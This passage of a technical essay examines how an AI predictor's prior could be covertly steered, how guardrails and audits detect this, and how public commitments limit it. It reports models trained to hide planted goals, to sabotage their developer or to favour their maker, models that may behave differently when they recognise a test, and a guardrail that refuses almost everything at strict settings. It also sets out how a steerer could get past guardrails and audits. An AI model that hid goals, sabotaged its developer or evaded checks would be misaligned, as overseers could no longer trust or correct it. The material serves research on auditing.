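$$k \le \sigma\sqrt{\pi/2} \approx 1.25\,\sigma,$$

the best rule is to ignore $k$ and adopt the policy whenever the estimate is positive. For larger $k$, the rule randomises when the estimate is close to zero.

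Qiu and Stoye apply the decision rule to a hypothetical proposal to raise the ability score that Colombian students need for a college subsidy. The data show the subsidy's effect only for students near the current cut-off, so the analyst has to assume how quickly the effect can change as scores rise. Raising the cut-off appears to lose about \$6,300 per affected student. For a small rise, the rule always recommends leaving the cut-off alone. For the largest rise, it recommends raising the cut-off with a probability of 0%, 11% or 24%, depending on which of three rates of change the analyst assumes. They call their choice of these rates ad hoc.

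The decision can also depend on whether someone looks for the worst case before or after seeing the data. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues find that, with several priors, choosing a rule beforehand and choosing an action afterwards generally lead to different decisions. In Lim's example, a planner believes that a policy's expected effect is zero, so before a study, the worst expected loss from approving the policy is zero. After the study, the worst expected loss averages $2p-1$, where $p$ is the study's accuracy, so a study that is 90% accurate makes the policy look worse by 0.8 on average. This happens because the calculation can use a different prior after each result. Lim proves that the inconsistency disappears if the set of priors allows any combination of choices across the identified sets, as Giacomini and Kitagawa's does.

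### The cautious guardrail

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* applies a similar idea to AI safety. Its guardrail uses the plausible hypothesis that gives the highest probability of harm, instead of the average over all hypotheses. It ranks the hypotheses by posterior probability and keeps a set $I_\alpha$, which contains each hypothesis whose posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of itself and all those ranked above it. The guardrail blocks an action if any hypothesis in $I_\alpha$ gives a probability of harm above the limit.

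The main proposition assumes that the data come from one hypothesis $i^*$ on a list (which may be infinite), that $i^*$ has a prior above zero, and that $\alpha < \delta\,P(i^*)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it is then true at every time and in every context that

$$P(\text{harm} \mid i^*, D) \;\le\; \max_{i \in I_\alpha} P(\text{harm} \mid i, D).$$

The proof uses the earlier result that the true hypothesis's posterior probably never falls below $\delta$ times its prior. That product is larger than $\alpha$, and the guardrail checks every hypothesis with a posterior above $\alpha$, so it probably checks the true one. The proposition doesn't require independent observations, and it allows observationally equivalent hypotheses. A simpler version in the same paper requires independent observations and hypotheses that all predict different data, so it doesn't cover data-silent queries.

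With the executive's prior ratio of 99 to 1, a guardrail that averages over the hypotheses estimated a 0.3% chance that the payment agent would cause serious harm, and approved it. With $\alpha$ at 0.001, the cautious guardrail blocks the agent because it keeps the hypothesis "only when watched", which has a weight of 1% and predicts a 20% chance of harm.

How far can someone lower the true hypothesis's prior before the protection fails? The condition requires $P(i^*) > \alpha/\delta$. With $\alpha$ at 0.001, this gives:

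| Prior of the true hypothesis | Chance that the guardrail ever drops it |
|---|---|
| 20% | At most 0.5% |
| 2% | At most 5% |
| 0.5% | At most 20% |
| 0.1% or less | No guarantee |

If the hypotheses fit equally well, as they do for the payment agent, the posterior equals the prior, so the guardrail keeps "only when watched" until its prior drops below 0.1%. The executive therefore needs a prior ratio of about 1,000 to 1, rather than the 21 to 1 that would have been enough with averaging. This is an improvement, but the clean record provides no evidence against a ratio of 1,000 to 1 either.

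A steerer may not need to lower the total prior. Suppose "only when watched" has a prior of 20%, but the steerer divides it into 1,000 equally likely versions, each describing a different way to misbehave. Each version has a weight of 0.02%, so the guardrail drops all of them and approves the agent. A simple average would have put the probability of harm at about 4%, high enough to block the agent. Using the higher of the two estimates would prevent this, but a steerer could still get the agent approved by setting the prior low enough to bring both estimates below the threshold.

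In the paper's own example of a tie, one hypothesis defines harm as harm that occurs, and the other as harm that somebody records. As long as the recording works, the two fit the data equally well, so the ratio of their probabilities stays equal to the prior ratio. With a small enough $\alpha$, the guardrail very probably keeps both hypotheses, so it can account for the possibility that tampering with the records is itself harmful.

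### When the range is too wide

A range from 0% to 89% helps a hospital very little. *Robust Bayesian Method for Refutable Models* (Liao, 2024) describes a worse case. Economists who study the effect of a treatment often assume that nobody does the opposite of what they are encouraged to do. If they drop this assumption entirely, the average effect on people who respond to the encouragement could generally be any size.

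The cautious guardrail has the same problem. The paper tests it on an agent that repeatedly chooses among ten slot machines, where any payout above a set limit causes an explosion that ends the game. When $\alpha$ was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent caused few explosions but earned little reward. When $\alpha$ was close to 1, explosions were frequent. At values in between, the guardrail performed much like the simple average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The paper leaves open how to limit this excess caution, but suggests having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour.

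One fair reply is that a wide range is correct when the data provide no information, and that A's 9% only looked more informative. But the hospital still has to act. It could use the regret rule or the breakdown point, or consider fewer priors. *Estimation Under Ambiguity* takes the last approach, using only a neighbourhood of priors around a benchmark.

For the liver question, the analyst could start from A's 10% prior chance of late damage given that the drug works, and contaminate it by 10%. The probability of late damage then ranges from 8% to 17%, so the hospital can buy the drug. If she starts from B's 90% instead, the range is 72% to 81%. A narrow range around a slanted benchmark is still slanted, and it may look more trustworthy than a single number because it seems to allow for doubt.

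### Who chooses the class of priors

The amount of contamination matters as much as the benchmark. Contaminating A's prior by 20% instead of 10% gives a range of 7% to 25%, and a cautious hospital would refuse the drug. Its decision changes at 14% contamination, so whoever picks the percentage has much the same power as someone who picks a prior. *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics* (Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read, 2021) calls the set of priors the key input of the analysis, and Liao also stresses that the choice of set affects the final bounds in his method.

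Giacomini and Kitagawa's original method avoids some of this problem because it allows every prior within the identified set, but the analyst still chooses the model that determines the set. If the analyst published the breakdown point of 14%, the hospital could judge the contamination for itself but would still have to trust the benchmark. The 22.5% figure requires no benchmark, so it seems better to publish that one.

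The cautious guardrail also makes it easier to steer a decision towards refusal. Bengio isn't very worried about spurious hypotheses, because they only make the system more careful, and he suggests that training can remove them by checking them against data. That check fails if a spurious hypothesis fits the data as well as the others do. A competitor of the drug company could get the drug refused by adding a hypothesis that liver damage is certain, with a weight of just over 0.1%. With averaging, that hypothesis would raise the estimate by only about 0.1 percentage points. A rule based on regret would at least take into account the patients who go without the drug.

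### Hypotheses outside the range

A range of priors can't cover a hypothesis that isn't in the hypothesis space. If a laboratory leaves late liver damage out of its hypotheses, the lowest and highest answers are both zero, and the range looks perfectly precise. The cautious guardrail's proposition doesn't apply either, because the true hypothesis has no prior.

Bengio suggests searching for missing hypotheses with a second, more exploratory generator, since a system will almost never generate hypotheses to which it already assigns very low probability. This should help find hypotheses that were left out by accident. But a developer who left some out on purpose would also control the second generator, unless outsiders could run their own.

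A laboratory could also widen the range by reserving some probability for a catch-all hypothesis and letting its predicted probability of harm vary from 0% to 100%. If the reserve is 5% and the catch-all fits the data as well as the listed hypotheses, an action with an estimated risk of 0.1% has a range of about 0.1% to 5.1%. A guardrail that blocks any action whose highest estimate exceeds 1% would then block every action, however safe. To approve this one, the laboratory would have to cut the reserve to about 0.9%, and its only evident reason for choosing 0.9% over 5% would be that it wants some actions to pass.

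## Detecting a tampered prior

A reserve of 0.9% looks suspicious if it is just low enough to get an action approved, but that isn't proof of tampering. The obvious test, comparing the system's predictions with data, can't work on the questions where steering is easiest.

### The limit on tests of fit

Let $P$ be the distribution of observable data that an honest prior implies, and $Q$ the one that a tampered prior implies. A test is any rule that looks at data and either raises an alarm or doesn't. The chance of an alarm depends only on the distribution of the data, so if $P$ and $Q$ are the same,

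$$\Pr\nolimits_Q(\text{alarm}) = \Pr\nolimits_P(\text{alarm}).$$

A test that flags 60% of such tampered priors therefore also flags 60% of honest ones. This holds exactly for laboratories A and B, so no test on recoveries can tell them apart.

If $P$ and $Q$ are only nearly the same, a standard inequality applies, which *Sample complexity of weak-signal latent-variable models* (2026) states in terms of a test's two error rates. It rearranges to

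$$\Pr\nolimits_Q(\text{alarm}) \le \Pr\nolimits_P(\text{alarm}) + \text{TV}(P,Q),$$

where TV is the total variation distance. The distance between the two data distributions is never larger than the distance between the two priors. If somebody changes 5% of a prior, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate can therefore catch the change at most 10% of the time, however large the dataset. A change of that size was enough to raise the estimated probability of strokes from 1% to 35%.

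A second version of the limit uses logarithmic loss. Let $K$ be the total extra loss that the tampered system incurs, on average, when the honest system is right. The false-alarm rate and the miss rate add up to at least $\frac{1}{2}e^{-K}$, so an auditor needs a $K$ of at least 1.6 to keep both below 5%. If the tampering adds an average loss of 0.0001 per record and the records are independent, that takes at least 16,000 records. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) improves the factor of 1/2 to about 0.69, which raises the minimum to over 19,000 records.

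Real auditors must distinguish a family of priors that an honest laboratory might pick from a family that a steerer might pick, which is harder than choosing between two known priors. A test can be guaranteed to catch every member of the second family more often than it raises false alarms only if the two families stay some minimum distance apart, even when the members of each family are averaged in any way. Bertanha and Moreira (2016), in *Impossible Inference in Econometrics*, trace this condition to a theorem from 1955. *Robust Likelihood Ratio Tests for Incomplete Economic Models* (2019) points out that if a distribution belongs to both families, the guaranteed detection rate can't exceed the false-alarm rate.

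Tampering can be hard to detect when nobody knows which way a steerer leaned, because the possible tampered priors may average out to the honest one. In an example from *A Power Analysis of the Conditional Randomization Test and Knockoffs* (2020), the honest distribution is uniform between 0 and 1, and the two possible tampered distributions are uniform over the lower half or the upper half. Both are far from the honest distribution, but their average equals it. As a result, for at least one of them, a test that uses one reading and has a 5% false-alarm rate detects the tampering no more than 5% of the time. An auditor faces a similar problem when either the manufacturer or its competitor might have paid for the prior.

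Passing a test is also weak evidence that a system is clean. *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (Fawkes, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2025) studies estimates of a treatment's effect that may be biased because nobody randomised the treatment. It proves that experimental data can reveal such a bias but can't show that it stays within stated limits, unless one assumes the bias varies smoothly between patients. The proof adds narrow spikes of bias that the data will almost never reveal, much like the notches in the enzyme example.

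An auditor with more access can still learn a lot, but must distinguish three conclusions: that the prior affects an answer, that the prior is unusual, and that somebody chose it to change the answer. Most of the methods below can support the first, the second, or both, but not the third.

### Reading the prior and the code

An auditor with access to the code can read any prior written as an explicit number, along with its change history. Code access is the kind of access most likely to reveal evidence of intent, but it is much less useful if the prior is implicit in the architecture and training procedure. The typical false alarm is a strange number that was a default in an earlier project and never got changed.

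A statistical check can show where the prior matters. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, raise the prior to a power slightly above or below 1, which strengthens or weakens it, and see which answers move. Here is the same check on the two laboratories, with larger powers to make the effect easier to see:

| Power | Late liver damage, A | Late liver damage, B | Fourth patient recovers, both |
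|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23% | 68% | 76% |
| 1 (unchanged) | 9% | 80% | 76% |
| 2 | 1% | 86% | 75% |

The prior clearly affects the answer to the liver question but hardly affects the answer to the recovery question. The check gives a warning for both laboratories, though, so an auditor can't use it to tell which of them tampered with its prior, if either did.

The check also misses two kinds of tampering. A prior of zero stays at zero whatever power it is raised to, so the check can't find a missing hypothesis. An even prior doesn't change either. If the payment agent's two hypotheses start at 1 to 1, the check raises no warning, although the estimated 10% chance of harm depends entirely on that ratio. Someone steering the prediction with access to the check would also keep adjusting the prior until the warnings stopped, a practice Kallioinen and colleagues warn users against.

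Other checks test whether a prior is unusual given the data. *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) places the prior in a larger family and tests whether the data favour a different member. In the paper's simulations, which compared two such families, the check based on each family was better at detecting the kind of conflict that family described. An auditor therefore has to guess what sort of tampering to look for. If the data have no bearing on a query, there is no conflict to find.

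### Asking questions and swapping names

An auditor who can only question a predictor can ask for each hypothesis's weight and the answer it implies, then redo the average to see which hypothesis is responsible for the predictor's answer. In Bengio and colleagues' design, the Predictor gives a probability for each statement in its explanation, and these probabilities feed into the final answer. If a plausible explanation didn't support the answer, the probabilities would be inconsistent, which training penalises. The researchers concede that beliefs the network can't express in words could stay hidden.

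However, B's 80% is as consistent as A's 9%, so the auditor learns where each number comes from but not whether it is reasonable. She will also miss any hypothesis that neither she nor the predictor mentions. Small inconsistencies are probably false alarms, because a trained network only approximates its posterior.

A more targeted method changes only who gains from the answer. The auditor describes the same drug twice, first as a product of the developer's owner and then as a rival's. *How to train your model organism* (2026) uses a similar swap to audit medical models with planted biases. An AI auditor starts with ten examples of a model's behaviour: three that show the bias, two with the patient's demographic group swapped, and five ordinary ones. It then investigates and judges the model biased or clean, or reports that the evidence is inconclusive. For the bias about race, the ordinary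 examples also mention random ethnicities, so that a mention of ethnicity doesn't give the bias away.

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, ran a large test of this kind on commercial models. They used 25 prompts to ask 21 models from seven companies about 206 negative news stories involving those companies, and had other AI models grade how favourable the answers were. They then estimated each model's extra leniency towards its own maker, adjusting for how bad each story was and how mild each model was in general. A score of 1 would mean a model was always entirely favourable to its maker and entirely unfavourable to everyone else.

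| Company | Extra leniency towards itself |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 |
| Alibaba, Meta, Google | No evidence of any |

Effects this small would be very hard to notice in a single conversation. Finke and Casper registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, so they probably didn't search for a result. But they say their experiment doesn't reveal the cause. A company may have caused the bias on purpose or by accident (for example, by training on its employees' writing), or the model may have developed a goal of protecting its maker. At all four companies, the newest models were the least partial, perhaps because the companies improved them or because these models are better at detecting tests.

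Swapping names won't detect a bias that doesn't depend on them, such as tripling the odds against late harm for every new drug. It can also wrongly suggest tampering when the name is real evidence. If a manufacturer's last three drugs damaged livers, an honest predictor should give its next drug a higher risk than a rival's.

### Other teams, new data and later outcomes

Suppose four separate teams put the risk of liver damage between 5% and 15%, and a fifth puts it at 80%. The fifth may still be the only one that is right. The agreement among the other four is weak evidence if they learned from the same text.

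An auditor can also compare two versions of a model from the same developer. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for the words whose predicted probability changed most after additional training. In a model with planted false beliefs, two words from those beliefs stood out: "Kotlin" (a programming language) and "chocolate". This method requires access to the earlier version and can't detect a slant already present in it. Honest updates also change word probabilities, so an unexpected word is a reason to investigate further, not proof of tampering.

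Data the developer has never seen can expose a hypothesis tailored to the old data. For example, a second trial lowered the stroke estimate from 35% to about 6%. But a predictor that nobody has tampered with may also do badly on new data if, for instance, the auditor's patients are much older than the developer's.

Scoring predictions against outcomes works best for a slant that affects many answers. If a developer has tripled the odds against late harm, drugs given a 12.5% chance of it will turn out harmful about 30% of the time. An auditor would need to follow roughly 60 independent drugs to tell these two rates apart with an error rate of 5% each way. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, work out how the number needed depends on the two error rates, including when a false accusation must be much rarer than a miss. However, drugs of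 the same class may all turn out harmful for the same reason, so a run of harmful drugs can make an honest predictor look slanted.

Outcome data also exist only for drugs that people take. If a predictor wrongly rates a harmless drug as toxic to the liver, hospitals refuse it, and there are no patient outcomes to show the error. Scoring predictions against outcomes is therefore better at catching a slant that favors the drug's manufacturer than one that favors a competitor.

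### Tracing an answer to its records

Naveiro and colleagues developed their method for attacking datasets, but point out that it can also be used to audit a decision. Give record $x_i$ a weight $w_i$, where 0 deletes it, 1 keeps it and 2 counts it twice. An answer that is the posterior average of some quantity $h$ then changes with the weight at the rate

$$\frac{\partial E(h)}{\partial w_i} = \text{Cov}\big(h,\ \log P(x_i \mid \theta)\big),$$

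where $\theta$ stands for the unknowns and the covariance is over their posterior. A record has a large influence if the values of $\theta$ that make it likely also give a high (or low) answer.

Deleting or doubling one recovery would change laboratory A's answer of 9% by less than a percentage point. Without any records, A's answer would be 5% and B's 45%, so the records can't explain why the two laboratories disagree. Changing or removing records seems to be one of the more useful checks for a data-silent query, because an answer that barely depends on the records must come mostly from the prior.

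The method can find a planted or duplicated record but not a deleted one, because a deleted record has no weight to vary. It can also raise a false alarm over a genuine but unusual patient, whose record can influence an answer as much as a fake one.

### Auditing experiments

Researchers can test auditors by planting something in a model and asking them to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 by training a model to treat 52 false claims as true. The claims were about the reward models that score answers during AI training. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, even when chocolate is completely inappropriate. The model learned to act on these claims and to hide that it did. Three of four teams uncovered this hidden objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only talk to it.

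Later that year, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* showed that AI agents could also uncover a planted goal. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested an AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, on 56 models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and had been trained not to confess. The auditor succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

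| Test | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| With the best tool, which has the model continue many varied texts | 58.0% |
| Hardest group of models, averaged over all tools | 22.2% |

Tools that examine the network's internals helped with some models but were less effective than the best questioning tools. One, which pushes a model's internal activity towards honesty, lowered the success rate to 22.3%. The models often reported faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time on these false leads.

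One of the planted behaviours resembles favouritism in a predictor. The model gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. The auditor rarely discovered this through conversation alone. Another tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation, and the model kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic. This led the auditor to compare how the model treated users from different laboratories, and the auditor identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

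All 56 models had something for the auditor to find, so these results don't show how often it would accuse a clean model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an AI auditor identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two benign ones. This is encouraging, but the test covered only five models, and the saboteurs weren't trying to hide.

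In *Distill to Detect* (2026), the auditors know that they are looking for a preference but not what it concerns. They get credit only for naming it, for example as a preference for Fanta, and not for reporting that the model seems biased. This strict standard is sensible for covert steering too, since a hospital can't do much with a vague report of bias.

AI systems may behave differently if they can recognise an audit, and most automated audits are easy to recognise. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) scored how hard audits are to distinguish from real use. Giving the auditor real instructions, tools and code raised the average score from 4.6% to 32.8%. This problem is less serious for a covertly steered predictor, because its slant doesn't depend on who is asking.

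The success rates probably overstate how easily an auditor could find a tampered prior. She can recognise that something is odd when a model adds chocolate unprompted, but a 9% chance of liver damage looks like an ordinary answer. She could get that number from laboratory A's predictor with one question and still have no reason to suspect tampering.

### Changes to deployed chatbots

The best-known cases of apparent interference with a deployed chatbot's answers concern Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI develops.

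| Date in 2025 | What happened | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| February | Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation | Users got Grok to show its instructions |
| May | Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations | The replies were obviously out of place |
| July | Grok looked up Musk's posts before answering a question about Israel and Gaza | Users saw the searches in its displayed reasoning |
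| July | Grok stopped naming misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation and named low birth rates | Musk had publicly promised to fix the earlier answer |

These cases differ in what they show about intent. Finke and Casper recount that xAI's head of engineering, Igor Babuschkin, confirmed the February change and blamed an employee for making it without approval. xAI also called the May change unauthorised. If both accounts are true, somebody meant to change the answers, but the company didn't. The searches for Musk's posts may not have involved an instruction, since Grok could have inferred from its maker's identity that Musk's opinion was relevant. In the last case, Musk had announced what he wanted.

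After the May incident, xAI began to publish Grok's instructions. Journalists at the *New York Times* later used them to test successive versions of Grok on the same political questions, and reported that by July its answers had moved to the right on more than half. Publication let outsiders connect changes in Grok's answers to changes in its instructions.

People discovered all four episodes in the table without a statistical test, because the instructions were in plain English, the searches were visible and the South African replies were absurd. A slanted prior would leave none of these signs, so the known cases are probably the clumsiest and a poor guide to how often developers interfere.

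### From an unusual prior to an accusation

Suppose that 2% of laboratories have tampered with their priors, and that an audit flags 60% of those and 10% of the honest ones. The probability that a flagged laboratory is guilty is

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.6}{0.02 \times 0.6 + 0.98 \times 0.1} \approx 11\%.$$

Most of the flagged laboratories are honest, even though the audit is fairly good. Suppose a log from one of them shows that engineers tried a dozen priors and kept the one with the lowest estimate of harm. If such a log is 50 times as likely at a guilty laboratory as at an honest one, the probability that this laboratory is guilty rises to 86%. Running the first audit again would add little, because the same unusual prior would trigger it again.

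Evidence of intent therefore has to come mainly from logs, messages and witnesses, unless the laboratory sealed its prior before the question arose. A laboratory can make an accusation very hard to prove by deleting its logs. But an auditor can help the hospital without accusing anyone. If she reports that the 9% comes almost entirely from the prior, the hospital can ask its own toxicologist for an estimate before it buys the drug.

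## Committing to a prior and hypothesis space in public

A laboratory that expects to face suspicion can fix its prior before anyone asks for a prediction and keep proof that it did so. Medical researchers have worked this way for about 25 years, and their experience gives some idea of what such a commitment achieves.

### What a developer could fix

Bengio and colleagues describe the prior of Scientist AI only in general terms. Anyone who built the system would have to choose many of the details, and could publish those choices.

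| Choice | Steering that becomes harder once it is fixed |
|---|---|
| Description language | Picking a language in which "no late damage" is short |
| Code that calculates the prior | Adding weight to one favoured hypothesis |
| The Explainer's training text, and its number of suggestions per question | Making the system unlikely to consider late damage |
| Data sources, and the rules for labelling a record as fact or claim | Dropping a ten-year follow-up, or promoting a manufacturer's claim to a fact |
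| Random seed, and the rule for ending training | Training many versions and releasing the favourite |
| Definition of harm, and the guardrail's threshold | Moving the threshold after seeing the probabilities |
| Rules for revision | Changing any of the above when an answer becomes inconvenient |

Ideally the developer would fix the first three before looking at any data, but most of the training text already exists. A partial substitute is to fix them before a particular batch of records arrives, such as the results of next year's drug trials.

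A developer can also avoid making some choices. If there are 16 established languages in which it could write its hypotheses, it could average the priors from all 16 instead of picking one. Every hypothesis would then keep at least a sixteenth of the prior it has in its most favourable language. By the earlier bound on lost fit, the average therefore loses at most 4 bits of fit over the whole dataset compared with the best of the 16.

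### Sealing a file without showing it

Full publication has drawbacks. It gives away trade secrets, and it shows outsiders which claims would be easiest to plant. A cryptographic commitment lets the developer fix its choices now and reveal them later:

1. The developer puts the choices in a file and adds a long random number.
2. It runs the file through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short number (256 bits, for a common one), and publishes that number with a date.
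3. Later it hands the file to an auditor, a court or the public. Anyone can recompute the hash and compare.

Changing one digit of the prior produces a completely different hash, and with a sound hash function it is practically impossible to find a second file with the same hash. The random number prevents others from working out the prior by guessing. If the file contained only laboratory A's 5% for late damage, a competitor could hash every whole percentage and find the match within 101 tries.

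A developer could seal a dozen priors and later open only the one it likes, which would be a form of specification search. To prevent this, a public registry could accept only one commitment per system and require the developer to open every commitment by a set date.

The method also works for billions of records. The developer hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left, the root of a Merkle tree. To prove that a ten-year follow-up is among a billion records, the developer has to reveal only that record and about 30 hashes. The doctors who ran the follow-up could ask for those hashes, and if the developer couldn't produce them, that would suggest the follow-up had been left out.

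### Connecting the file to the released model

A hash shows that a file existed on a certain date, but not that the released model came from that file. A laboratory could publish the hash of a sound prior and train its predictor with a different one.

Zero-knowledge proofs could close this gap by letting a developer prove that it carried out a specified computation on sealed inputs without revealing them. Checking such a proof takes seconds at most, but producing one is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of fine-tuning for a model with 3 to 13 billion parameters takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At three minutes each, 10,000 steps would take about three weeks on one processor. These figures are for a kind of fine-tuning that needs relatively little computation and changes only a small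 add-on to the model. The original training of a large model involves far more computation.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) comes closest to what a predictor would need. Its proofs refer to a sealed list of data sources, the code that prepared the data, and rules about which records are eligible. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a similar system, ZkAudit, in which the developer seals its data and weights and auditors can then request the result of any calculation on them. For example, an auditor could ask how many records about the new drug the laboratory had labelled as facts.

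The random seed is easy to overlook. A developer can train models from 50 seeds and release the one it prefers, and a proof that it carried out every training step correctly would still be valid. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a proof that the finished model is close to the best possible one for the sealed data, however the developer reached it. This would suit Scientist AI, whose training objective has a single optimum, but the method covers only problems with a much simpler mathematical structure than training a neural network. A simpler precaution is to take the seed from a public lottery held after the developer has sealed everything else.

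Other checks need less computation but prove less. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method in which the trainer keeps a chained record of hashes for every step and a checking program reruns a random 1% of the steps. In tests on models with up to 2 billion parameters, this lengthened training by at most 19% and caught nearly all attempts to add or omit data in the amounts that poisoning attacks use. Smaller changes are harder to catch. As a rough guide, if each step has a 1% chance of being checked, the program has a 95% chance of checking at least one of 300 altered steps, but only a 1% chance of checking a single altered step. The fast version also assumes that the trainer can't reverse-engineer the checking program, which runs on the trainer's own machines.

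Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical to prove every training step of a language model, so in *zkLLMPoT* they prove a property of the trained model instead. The trainer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves how the committed model scores on them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the main operations take 131 seconds to prove. A hospital could use the same sequence to check that nobody adjusted the predictor after hearing the hospital's question, but it would learn nothing about how the developer chose the prior.

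No technical check on training exists yet for the largest models. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) estimate in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that a working prototype could be ready in about 36 months (mid-2029) and would add 2–10% to the cost of training. In their plan, the trainer publishes one hash of the architecture, dataset and initial weights before training starts, and an independent device records the traffic between the trainer's computers. They list 13 unsolved problems, so the date may be optimistic. The plan leaves out reinforcement learning, but that matters less for LawZero's Predictor, whose design forbids rewards for the consequences of its answers.

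If all of this worked perfectly, a hospital would know that the sealed recipe had produced the model, but a recipe containing laboratory B's prior would pass as easily as one containing laboratory A's.

### What preregistration has achieved in science

Scientists make a similar commitment when they preregister a study, which means filing its hypotheses and main outcome in a public registry before they have results. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reviewed 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials and none of the earlier ones.

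This drop is very unlikely to be due to chance, but registration isn't the only thing that changed. Ordinary heart care improved over those decades, so new treatments could add less, and researchers may have tested the most promising ideas first. Kaplan and Irvin did rule out two other explanations, industry funding and the choice between a placebo and an active comparison. Twelve of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, which may be better evidence for the effect of registration than the drop itself, because researchers free to choose their main outcome afterwards could have presented those trials as successes.

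Registered reports go further, because a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the result. In 2021, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared 71 such papers in psychology with 152 ordinary ones. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Many of the registered reports were replications, which might fail more often, but the figure was still only 50% among the 30 original studies. However, researchers may choose this format for their riskier ideas. The comparison also combines two effects of the format, which discourages searching for a positive result and allows failures to be published.

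Brodeur and colleagues examined the effect of registration separately from that of a detailed analysis plan. They collected 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials published in 15 economics journals between 2018 and 2021, and looked for the surplus of barely significant results that specification searches produce. Registered and unregistered studies showed similar signs of searching. Studies with a complete analysis plan, which sets out the outcomes and regressions in advance, showed significantly less sign of it. Careful researchers may be more likely to write such plans, so the plans may not explain the whole difference.

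Someone also has to compare the paper with the plan. Ben Goldacre and colleagues did this for 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found misreported outcomes in 58, often because the authors had dropped a planned outcome or added a new one without saying so.

Announcing a "broad and neutral" prior is roughly like registering a study without an analysis plan, as some of the economists Brodeur studied did, and there is little reason to expect the announcement to restrain anyone. Publishing the code for the prior would be much closer to registering a full plan.

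### Priors fixed before a clinical trial

In Bayesian clinical trials, researchers commit to a prior, and some use two. A sceptical prior is centred on no effect and gives large effects a low probability, while an enthusiastic prior is centred on the benefit the drug's supporters hope for.

Suppose supporters hope that a drug saves 8 patients in every 100. The sceptical prior is a bell curve centred on 0 and the enthusiastic prior is one centred on 8, both with a standard deviation of 4. A trial finds that the drug saves 8 in every 100, with a standard error of 4. A trial four times as large also finds 8, with a standard error of 2.

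| Prior | Probability of any benefit, small trial | Large trial |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 92% | 99.98% |
| Flat | 97.7% | 99.997% |
| Enthusiastic | 99.8% | over 99.99% |

If the researchers have agreed to call the drug a success above 97.5%, the small trial convinces everyone except the sceptic, and the large one convinces the sceptic too. A trial's supervisors can stop it early for success only when the sceptic is convinced, and for failure only when the enthusiast no longer expects the drug to work.

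The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, set out its current policy in a January 2026 draft, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*. The FDA asks companies to specify and justify the full prior in the trial's protocol. Companies should also simulate what happens if the data contradict the prior, and it is often helpful to repeat the analysis with a prior that carries little information. The FDA mentions sceptical priors as an option but says they haven't been standard practice in drug development. Companies more often want to use data from earlier trials to support a new one. The makers of Rebyota, a treatment for a recurrent gut infection, combined two trials in this way, and the FDA approved it in 2022.

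The FDA's draft guidance isn't binding, and the final version won't be either. It was still a draft in June 2026, according to Clinical Leader's trade newsletter *FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods* (2026), and no final version appears to have followed.

In *Dangers of Bayesian analyses and how to address them*, a response to the FDA's announcement, Oke (2026) also asks for a reference analysis without any informative prior, and for priors based on published research instead of one expert's opinion. He suggests translating a prior into imaginary data that the analyst adds to the real data, so that readers can judge both by the same standards. Laboratory A's 10% chance of late damage, given that the drug works, might become ten imaginary drugs, one of which damaged the liver. A toxicologist could then ask which ten drugs Laboratory A had in mind, since 12 of the 20 real drugs in the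 class damaged the liver.

The liver question has no reference analysis, though, because without a prior there is no answer to report.

### Ways around a commitment

The simplest way around a commitment is to seal a slanted prior. This works whenever the steerer can foresee the question, which he often can. A drug spends years in trials before hospitals can buy it, so an AI developer whose owner makes the drug knows long in advance what hospitals will ask. A general rule sealed before the drug was invented is therefore much better evidence that nobody wrote it for that drug than a rule sealed a month before the sale, which is poor evidence.

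The FDA draft suggests that a company may do well to decide how it will borrow from earlier trials while it is still blinded to their results. Similarly, the people who write a predictor's rule for drug classes could do so without knowing which drugs the owner sells or which class each drug belongs to. Committing in advance may not be enough to prevent steering, though, because in economists' models an adviser can also commit to a rule that serves him.

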